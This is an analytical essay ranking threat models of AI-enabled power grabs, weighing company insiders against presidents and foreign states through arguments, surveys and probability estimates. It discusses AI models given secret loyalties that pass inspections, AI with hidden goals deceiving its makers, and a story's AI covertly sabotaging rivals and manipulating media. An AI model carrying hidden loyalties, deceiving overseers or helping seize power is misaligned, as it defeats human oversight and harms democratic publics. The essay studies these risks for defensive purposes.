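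In her forum post, Hadshar notes that people often work on measures that help with only one threat, such as power grabs, gradual disempowerment, or governments that neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from AI. That might be fine if the threats were about equally important. She asks for more analysis of how important each one is and how they interact, in case one turns out to matter much more than the others.

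## The case for ranking the insider route low

Amodei ranks AI companies last among four kinds of actor, but the more detailed reasons to doubt the insider route come from people who weren't ranking actors. Some think power may stay spread out even if AI improves a great deal. Others argue that organisations change too slowly for a sudden takeover, that subtle influence has too little effect on politics, or that a sensible plotter wouldn't trust the AI. These arguments don't all have to be right, because one insurmountable obstacle is enough to stop a plot. But an argument that makes every route less likely supports ranking insiders below presidents or foreign powers only if it weakens the insider route more than the others.

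### Power may stay distributed

Hadshar thinks extreme power concentration is likely enough to be very concerning, but also lists reasons why it might not happen. One is that AI might never become powerful enough. If there is a low ceiling on AI's skills, such as persuasion or AI research, the company with the best AI will have an excellent product but little extra power.

A low ceiling on AI research would hurt insiders' chances more than anyone else's. With mediocre AI, a president would still have an army, a police force and a budget, and a foreign state would still have its missiles. A self-coup doesn't require AI at all, as Venezuela showed. However, a low ceiling is less plausible now than when Hadshar's profile came out in December 2025, because by August 2026 AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

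Even if AI does much of the research, each improvement might speed up the next one only slightly. The result might be no intelligence explosion, or a small one that ended and let other developers catch up. Hadshar adds that progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing power when they run, which more companies could afford.

Some evidence suggests that AI is still weak at parts of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, leading AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, so this result may not last. The result also matters less if AI companies can make most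 of their progress through work that is easy to check.

Weak feedback would make it harder for a company to get far ahead of everyone else, or for a foreign state to gain a sudden lead over its rivals. It would do much less to stop a president who wanted obedient military robots, because the president could buy them from any of several similar suppliers.

Finally, people who have power now will try hard to keep it. Hadshar counts voters, civil society and the media among those who hold power in a democracy. Existing institutions and ordinary regulation might be enough to share out the gains from automation and stop people misusing large AI workforces.

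Anyone who seeks absolute power faces resistance from the people who would lose by it, and a chief executive faces more than a president does because the president is one of those people. Hadshar writes that this resistance depends on people being "able to tell what's going on", which a secret loyalty would prevent. Resistance is therefore a much better defence against a company that openly challenges the state than against one that pretends to serve it.

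### Organisations change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to transform society. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, though they expect AI to take over AI research gradually rather than in a sudden jump. But they think new capabilities have large effects only after people turn them into useful products and reorganise their work around them.

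Electricity is one of their examples. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars have also been slow to arrive. The AlphaZero program learned to play games such as chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers needed more than two decades to improve self-driving cars in a similar way, because mistakes on public roads can kill people.

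If armies and governments adopt AI this slowly, a chief executive who plans to take power through their systems may have to wait many years, which gives other people more time to discover the plan or pass laws against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before they trust it with important decisions. These tests should catch unreliable systems, but they might miss one that is secretly loyal to the executive, because it could perform perfectly in every minor role and still be used in a coup.

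Slow adoption would delay anyone who needed an automated army, including a president. But a president could begin a self-coup with human officials before the robots were ready, and a foreign state could fight with the army it already had. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding become far more important than catastrophes caused by uncontrollable AI. Their argument counts most against a sudden takeover by a company, and much less against a ruler gradually using AI to tighten control.

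Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap, because most of Forethought's paths to a coup involve the armed forces. Armies may adopt AI more slowly than businesses, or faster if they fear a rival, and the history of factories isn't enough to tell which.

Some plots might not need anyone else to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations, which adopt AI slowly. They therefore base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on making society more resilient to attacks. They were writing about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but the same exception would apply to a chief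 executive who hacked an army or secretly built a private one.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were still arguing that human and organisational change would determine how quickly AI affected the world. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but companies would still have to spend years on clinical trials unless somebody reformed drug testing. The researchers held this view even though they described advanced AI as transformative, expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research.

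Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make exclusive access harder to maintain. In their essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced capabilities are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. Whether this is reassuring depends on how fast AI is improving. In Kastner's story, a chief executive quietly takes over with a lead of three to six months.

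*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, treats the speed of adoption as a key point of disagreement. People who expect rapid adoption think that highly capable AI could overcome many of the usual barriers itself, by adapting to each organisation, solving its own deployment problems and learning on the job. AI might, for example, redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor couldn't do. People who expect slow adoption reply that regulatory approval, legal liability and new infrastructure would take time however capable the AI was.

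The review also cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their economies over those that invented it. If AI follows this pattern, a country's ability to use AI widely will matter more than having the best model, and a chief executive would be less able to rule through a technical lead. The pattern would also reduce the threat from a foreign state that merely reaches advanced AI first and increase the threat from one that is unusually good at putting AI to work.

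Slow institutions offer no protection against a plotter who moves faster than they do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that if AI progress suddenly accelerates, regulators and democratic procedures might fall behind, and political elites might temporarily gain more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Small differences in skill between AI providers might also turn into large differences in power, a danger that favours company leaders rather than rulers. An AI company can probably start using its own models well before a legislature learns to supervise them, so slow adoption is a better obstacle to the last step of an insider's plan than to the first.

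### Influence may not be enough

In Kastner's story, the AI gives the chief executive better advice than it gives his rivals, slightly sabotages them at important moments, and promotes flattering stories about him on social media. One reader commented that such subtle manipulation would probably raise the executive's odds of becoming dictator tenfold at most. The reader thought the head of an AI company would have so little chance without a secretly loyal AI that even a tenfold increase wouldn't make success likely.

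The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. With invented starting points, multiplying the odds by ten has these effects:

- A 0.1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 999. These become 10 to 999, or a chance of about 1 per cent.
- A 1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 99. These become 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent.
- A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. These become 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent.

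Someone who starts with a 1 per cent chance would have to multiply the odds by 99 to get an even chance.

The reader compared the AI's position to TikTok's a few years earlier. TikTok influenced what huge numbers of people saw, but the reader doubted that it could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, even if it had wanted to. A large shift in power is hard to hide from the people who are losing it, so the AI might have to manipulate the media fairly blatantly and then discredit anyone who complained, which would be much riskier. The reader called all this a low-confidence guess.

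Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate it across the internet, and that the chief executive already had power and prestige and could take credit for many of AI's benefits. The reader thought this last point made it a very different scenario. If a chief executive had a 10 per cent chance of taking over without a secret loyalty, that alone would be alarming, and the secret loyalty would be a distraction.

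More importantly, the reader conceded that the objection had assumed an AI only somewhat better than humans at politics, whereas the one in the story was far better. The reader thought the plan would more likely than not succeed with an AI that good.

Nobody knows whether AI will become that good at politics. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that existing tests of persuasion involve only small stakes, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. On AXRP, Davidson was more impressed by an experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI researched the people it was addressing and made up emotional stories to suit them. As Davidson remembered it, the AI ranked at or near the top 1 per cent for persuasiveness.

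These views are compatible, because people lose nothing by changing their minds on Reddit. An AI could win almost every argument there and still fail to persuade a general to give up an army. But the people in Kastner's story don't know they are helping someone take over, so a plotter might not need to persuade anyone to knowingly act against their own interests. Davidson also expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at persuasion or coding, because it is hard to give an AI clear feedback on whether a political plan would work.

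Rulers could use the same kinds of influence, and a president starts much closer to absolute power. If AI multiplied everyone's odds by ten, somebody with a 10 per cent chance would become the favourite, while somebody with a 0.1 per cent chance would still almost certainly fail. This is a good reason to rank insiders below presidents, but only if insiders have to rely on influence. An earlier version of Kastner's story had a military coup instead, which Kastner changed after deciding that an AI able to defeat the human army could probably take power less crudely. The chief executive in that story might still be able to use force if influence didn't work.

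### The AI might betray the plotter

Filan's objection that a secretly loyal AI might really be loyal to itself depends partly on how much risk a plotter would accept. On AXRP, he considered company leaders who were 95 per cent confident that the AI was loyal to them. They would still face a one-in-20 chance that their coup would help an AI take over, and people who run AI companies already seem to live quite comfortably. Filan thought they would need to be very sure of the AI before taking that risk.

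Davidson replied that an AI can be capable of deceiving its makers without being inclined to. The company might have examined the model's internal workings throughout training and found good evidence that it had no goals of its own. Hiding a loyalty might not even show that the AI could deceive the company, because the company could train it to pass some tests and keep a more sophisticated one that the AI had never practised for and might fail.

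Davidson also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI could hide goals of its own. A plotter might have a million AI systems working out how to train a model to pass every inspection, whereas a model with its own hidden goals would have to work out for itself what the tests were, how to pass them and when to act.

On the one-in-20 risk, Davidson pointed out that a company has to accept some risk of misalignment whenever it releases a powerful model. If it has already accepted a 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent risk, adding a secret loyalty might not increase it much.

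Davidson conceded that a plotter would have to rush the AI into the army, which someone afraid of misalignment would hesitate to do. But he expected companies to deploy their AI widely anyway because they wouldn't be worried enough. Filan accepted that if a plotter needed to deploy only 20 per cent more AI than planned, the added risk probably wouldn't change the plotter's decision.

This argument therefore applies best to cautious plotters and not at all to overconfident ones. Hadshar makes the related point that widespread fear of misalignment could lead people to deploy less AI, leaving any plotter with fewer systems to use.

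A president has much the same problem but doesn't need an AI that is good at lying. A chief executive who relies on a secret loyalty does need one, but probably has better ways to test that loyalty. A foreign intelligence service that tampered with another country's model might have the least opportunity to check whether the model was loyal.

### If some of the arguments fail

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of these four arguments has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that any one of them, if right, would be enough to stop a chief executive. If the arguments were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be only about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they were either all right or all wrong, it would be 50 per cent. The arguments are probably partly dependent, because several could fail at once if AI quickly became far more capable than people.

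The slow-change argument could hold even if the first two reasons for expecting power to stay distributed fail. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. But it fails if AI can overcome the barriers to its own adoption, or if the plotter doesn't need other organisations to adopt AI. The reader who raised the tenfold-odds objection accepted that it fails if AI becomes far better than people at politics.

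The fear of betrayal could outlast both, and might grow, because a more capable AI may be harder to check. It would disappear only if the company had tests it could trust. But a president with equally capable AI would have reason to be afraid too, so this argument gives more reason to lower the estimated chance of a coup than to rank insiders lower.

Resistance from people already in power separates the two routes more clearly. It depends on someone discovering the plot while the police and army still obey the government, not on AI being weak or slow to spread. A president who learned of a chief executive's plan in time could order an arrest, but officials who discovered a president's plan would have to act against the person they work for.

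## What the probability estimates and surveys say

Only a few people have estimated these risks, and they were mostly answering different questions. Davidson estimated the chance of a coup in one country, while the AI Futures Project estimated the chance that one kind of person would end up ruling the world. The larger surveys covered concentrated power in general, or the health of democracies, so their percentages aren't comparable with the others.

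### Davidson's 10 per cent

Davidson gave an estimate twice in the summer of 2025, first in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, released on 17 July. The host, Gus Docker, asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Davidson guessed 10 per cent for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which carried the same interview. He would have said about 2 per cent based only on existing political trends, without AI.

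When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson didn't give a number. He said he wouldn't see a risk that soon if AI couldn't speed up AI research. But he couldn't rule out that AI would automate that research within three years and that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later. That would leave the fifth year for somebody to use it to take power.

Davidson doesn't think the risk is constant over the 30 years. He told Docker that it would probably emerge and play out within a single four-year period, perhaps with no election in the middle. If the country came through that period with AI systems that upheld the balance of power, it could be much safer from coups than democracies are today. His 10 per cent is therefore mostly a guess about how one dangerous period will go. A constant risk of about 0.35 per cent a year, or about 1.7 per cent over five years, would also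 add up to 10 per cent over 30 years, but it would be a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

This may be why Davidson gave the same "very made up" 10 per cent on AXRP in August, when Filan asked about the United States without mentioning a date. Davidson added that his estimate for AI takeover was about the same.

When Filan asked him to explain it, Davidson began with three things he considered fairly likely: very few companies will build superintelligent AI, little will restrain their chief executives, and those executives will want somewhat more influence than they have. He thought Elon Musk was already seeking more influence by altering Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked.

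Davidson then came to two steps that he thought less likely. A company executive would have to do something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would also have to work, which means getting the loyalty into military systems and being confident that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. He suggested 40 per cent for each step:

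- 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 per cent

Davidson wanted only a rough range, so the gap between 16 and 10 doesn't matter much. The "fairly likely" conditions could account for it if their combined chance were about 60 per cent.

It matters more which coups the figure covers. Filan had asked about AI-enabled coups in general, and the Forethought report they were discussing covers rulers and soldiers as well as company leaders, so the 10 per cent should cover all of them. But both of Davidson's uncertain steps describe a company executive. He seems to have noticed this as he spoke. He said the number should perhaps be higher because there was a company route and an executive-branch route, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up".

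The total depends a great deal on this. If 10 per cent covers both routes and they are equally likely, each has a chance of about 5 per cent. If it covers only the company route, and the president's route is also 10 per cent and independent of it, the chance of at least one coup is nearly twice as high:

- 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19 per cent

With 16 per cent for each route, the same calculation gives about 29 per cent. But the routes probably aren't independent. Weak oversight would help both a president and a chief executive, while a successful coup by one would usually prevent a coup by the other. If only one of them can succeed, the probabilities can simply be added, so two routes at 10 per cent each give 20 per cent.

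Davidson's estimate of the chance of a coup by company insiders might be 5, 10 or 16 per cent, depending on how one interprets a few of his spoken remarks. He gave no separate figure for a coup by a president.

### A chief executive as dictator

Of the groups covered here, only the AI Futures Project gives a separate estimate for company leaders. In October 2025 its members guessed the probability that a chief executive would use AI to become effectively dictator of the world, assuming humans avoid an AI takeover. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, with no time limit. They said the probability would be higher if it included a small group seizing power together, so the figure for company insiders as a whole should be higher.

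Each guess assumes that humans avoid an AI takeover, so multiplying it by the chance that they do gives the unconditional probability. Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent, which would make the multiplier 0.9.

| Chance of AI takeover | Lowest guess becomes | Highest guess becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 15 per cent |
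| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

The calculation treats the two outcomes as exclusive, so a chief executive whose AI later turned on him wouldn't count as a dictator.

Views about AI takeover affect the results less than the differences between the team's guesses do. Even a 50 per cent chance of takeover only halves the guesses, whereas the highest guess is ten times the lowest. The members may also disagree about AI takeover, in which case no single row of the table applies to all of them. If the person who guessed 20 per cent thought takeover had a 50 per cent chance, and the person who guessed 2 per cent thought it had a 10 per cent chance, their results would be 10 and 1.8 per cent, a narrower range than any row shows.

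The team didn't publish a matching figure for heads of state, though it considers them a threat too.

### Forecasts of democratic decline

The surveys involve many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

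The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian in its democracy index. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay roughly the same through 2040.

The institute also asked forecasters to suppose that AI progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In that case, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies on the list would become authoritarian by 2040, bringing the total to at least four. The chance of five or more was 5 per cent. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

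These answers imply a rough figure for each country. Suppose that every one of the eight democracies has the same chance, *p*, of becoming authoritarian, and that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least two do so is then:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − 8*p*(1 − *p*)⁷

This comes to 25 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. With the same *p*, the chance that at least three become authoritarian is about 6 per cent, close to the experts' 5 per cent.

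The assumptions are crude. The eight countries are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada, and the experts may worry about some far more than others. Whatever undermines one democracy could also undermine its neighbours. Still, the result is close to Davidson's 10 per cent for the United States.

The resemblance shouldn't count for much, because Davidson's figure allows for slow AI progress while this one assumes rapid progress. The assumed pace can change the panel's answers substantially. The median expert put the chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. If slow progress also made democratic decline much less likely, the unconditional figure per country would be well below 12 per cent.

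The two estimates also count different events. An elected government can become authoritarian by weakening the courts and the press over 14 years, without a coup and with little help from AI. The index might also miss an insider who had really taken over, such as the shogun-like chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story.

The forecasters who wrote about surveillance and repression probably had governments in mind. But they were asked how many countries would become authoritarian, not who would run them.

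### MIT's survey of experts

The highest figure for the shortest period comes from the study by Saeri and colleagues, whose core team mostly work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. This process, called the Delphi method, is meant to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding the question.

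Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 80 said they had relevant knowledge of power centralisation. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave catastrophic harm from power centralisation an 18 per cent chance by 2030 (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 per cent) if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The average fell to 11 per cent if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

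In a separate question, all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. If the experts had picked at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent.

The experts' 18 per cent chance within five years covers a broader risk than Davidson's 10 per cent within 30. They were judging "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which was defined to include growing inequality. Any one of several outcomes was enough to count as catastrophic harm, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and worldwide democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. The same scale put an authoritarian takeover with a breakdown of democratic institutions one level lower, under "severe", so a coup in a single country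 might not have counted as catastrophic.

The experts' written comments show that they understood the risk in different ways. Two were worried about monopoly. One of them pointed out that ten companies, most of them AI companies, made up 38 per cent of the S&P 500, and the other expected established companies to use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new AI laboratories. A third expert was worried about companies and governments working together, and imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance.

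The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, quotes an expert who called this "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That points towards companies, but it is one person's comment, and a company could capture the benefits of AI without coming close to controlling a government.

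Experts in the survey also rated how responsible different actors were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the highest ratings for most risks. These ratings don't rank actors by the threat they pose, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of causing a harm, being able to prevent it and having a duty to do so. A regulator that ought to stop a takeover and a chief executive who might attempt one could therefore both score highly.

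The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not practised forecasters, that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Only people with relevant knowledge of a risk were asked about it, which could raise the estimates further, since people tend to study what alarms them. The experts disagreed especially about power centralisation and a few other risks that, like it, have no historical base rate.

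### What summit attendees wanted to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees which problems should receive more or less of the field's resources. Of the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, 43 wanted more or much more to go to AI-enabled human takeover. Its average score was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the highest for any risk in the survey. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mainly because people who expected AGI to arrive later wanted it to receive less.

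These answers aren't estimates of likelihood, because people may also favour a problem that few others are working on. One respondent said that all the problems were extremely important and that the answers mostly reflected which were neglected.

When the organisers published the results online, a reader objected that they came from an echo chamber. The reader said the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders of the field. The reader guessed that this circle represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

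One of the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain beliefs, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But the organisers had recommended memos only at the beginning, and attendees' votes soon decided which ones were most prominent. The organiser did not have full data, but also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

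That reply deals with the memos better than with the invitations, because if most of the guests already agreed, it hardly matters when they did the reading. Another reader listed groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of those groups had been decently represented.

The wording of the question also made the average answer hard to interpret. The first reader suspected that some attendees had assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others had voted to expand almost everything.

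The survey's main drawback for comparing routes is that it covered all human takeovers in one item. The item's example was a permanent authoritarian state, which may have made people think of governments. One respondent commented that the risk of an authoritarian state was likely to come from the national security establishment. The other 42 people who wanted more resources may have been thinking of presidents, chief executives or both.

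### Which figures can be compared

| Source and date | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None | About 10% |
| Davidson, AXRP, August 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | None | About 10% |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | A chief executive becomes dictator | None given | Humans avoid AI takeover | 2–20% |
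| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | 2030 | No further safeguards | 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | 11% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | Two of eight large democracies become authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid AI progress | About 25% |

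Davidson's estimate and the AI Futures Project's are the closest to each other. A chief executive who ruled the world would also rule the United States, so anyone who gives that outcome an 18 per cent chance should give at least 18 per cent to somebody taking over the United States. Davidson's 10 per cent is therefore consistent with the bottom of the team's range but too low for the top. The conflict would shrink if Davidson counted only illegal seizures of power, because the chief executive in the team's story does not need to seize power illegally.

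Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours, about 0.3 per cent for permanent totalitarian rule in the next century, is below the bottom of the team's range. Both could be right if most such chief executives eventually lost power or ruled too mildly to count as totalitarian. Up to three in ten of these dictatorships could be permanent and totalitarian if the team's 1 per cent figure is right, but fewer than one in fifty if the 18 per cent figure is.

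The figures do not support a ranking of the three routes. A ranking would require estimates for at least two routes from the same people, with the same time horizon and definition of success. None of the sources provides these, and none gives a figure for the foreign route.

Davidson compared countries and companies in words, telling Docker that outgrowing the rest of the world was pretty plausible for a country and a lot harder for a company, though still "surprisingly plausible". This ranks states ahead of companies only for economic domination. Davidson thought a company was more likely to start outgrowing the world and then use its wealth to seize political control.

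Nearly all of the 2 per cent that Davidson gave for existing political trends must come from presidents, since he considers mature democracies robust against military coups and a company leader has no army. If his 10 per cent includes that 2 per cent, AI adds about 8 percentage points, and company insiders would need more than 5 of those 8 to overtake presidents. If insiders accounted for 6 of the added points, they would lead by 6 per cent to 4, but if AI helped both equally, presidents would lead by the same margin. Davidson told Docker that companies were unconstrained and the executive branch poorly constrained, which is compatible with either result.

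## How far ahead one company gets and whether it can hide an AI's loyalty

The insider route depends much more than the others do on how far the leading AI company gets ahead of everyone else and whether its leaders can hide whom an AI really obeys. A president could buy obedient robots from a company with no lead and say openly that they obey the president. A chief executive probably needs to have a large lead or keep the AI's loyalty secret, and some plans require both. People who disagree about these two questions may therefore rank the routes differently even if they agree about everything else.

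### What a lead is worth

Exclusive access to much better AI helps a company's leaders because nobody else can check their systems, defend against them or offer the army an alternative. If two or three developers are about equally good, each can do all three. Davidson said on AXRP that two separate companies would provide a lot of the protection. If one company's system were secretly loyal to somebody, that would be little reason to think the other's was too, or that the two were colluding. Even if both had secret loyalties, they would probably serve different people.

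Filan suggested that no company can keep a big discovery to itself for long, because employees change jobs and there is some corporate espionage. Davidson agreed that this probably evens out the competition, and he would welcome it if it left two or three leading companies instead of one. Because AI systems don't move to rival companies, the effect would fade as they replaced human employees.

Rivals may still be poor auditors. Forethought gives two reasons why an auditor might miss a secret loyalty: the auditor's AI may be weaker than the developer's, or the auditor may have too little access to the model's internal workings or training data. A rival with equally good AI avoids the first problem but would probably get less access than any other auditor, because companies don't want to show competitors how they train their models. Someone would have to require these audits or put a trusted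 third party in charge of them.

A lead of a few months is also worth more when AI is improving quickly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If two companies follow the same path at different times, the one in front can handle longer tasks by these factors:

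- 3 months ahead: 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 times as long
- 6 months ahead: 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long
- 12 months ahead: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times as long

If the doubling time halved, a six-month lead would give a company as large an advantage as a one-year lead does now. A company could therefore become much more powerful than its rivals even if its lead in months didn't grow.

These factors depend only on the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's findings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

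### How much of the research AI already does

The most direct evidence about acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of this. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI.)

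This makes any lead more valuable, but it widens Anthropic's lead only if Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. OpenAI seems to be speeding up too. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. If both companies automate research at the same pace, neither gains on the other, though both may pull away from governments and independent auditors.

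The agents were also much better at some tasks than others, succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI said in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to release a model. For now this counts against the insider route, because a chief executive can't get rid of the staff who might notice a plot while the research still depends on them.

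Cost, however, favours a small group of rich companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which few organisations can pay for. That expense doesn't explain why one rich company would beat the others.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model helps. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. A company that kept its newest model to itself might get a similar advantage over rivals with older ones, and could use it to build the next model sooner. But this was a small pilot with one easily scored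 task. Doing one task faster doesn't speed up a whole research programme by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power.

AI does worse on tasks where success is hard to check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its staff could use, and none was good enough. The best attempts, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model's attempts had been clearly below it. If deciding what to research remains a human skill, a company's lead will depend partly on people who can quit or talk to a journalist. That would hold insiders back, though the improvement over one year suggests this may not last.

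In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, which was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

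METR and Naam can both be right because they measure different things. METR's task lengths are for tasks with checkable answers at a 50 per cent success rate, while Naam's are for messier, real research at a stricter 80 per cent. Naam's measure is probably the better guide to when a chief executive could do without researchers, because AI replacing them would have to do the messy work too. Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, so a runaway lead may be further off than the benchmark suggests.

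### How closely the companies match

In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. The same three companies made the strongest public models in late 2026, and the leader was changing quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first in late October. In November, it ranked an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second.

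Naam's figures also suggest a small gap. Going from nine minutes to 16 is about 0.8 of a doubling, which takes three months at METR's rate. This estimate is very rough because the two companies' staff give their AI different work, and the gap would be longer if performance on real work doubles more slowly. Still, a lead of about three months that regularly passes from one company to another is weak support for ranking insiders first.

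Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed ones. They limit how much a leading company can charge and how far it can get ahead of the public. They would be less useful for checking on the company, because an auditor who relied on them would have weaker AI than the company does.

All these comparisons depend on what companies release or disclose, and the best models are internal. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. That argument fails once internal models are included. The race could therefore be less close than it looks from outside, although the runner-up also has unreleased models.

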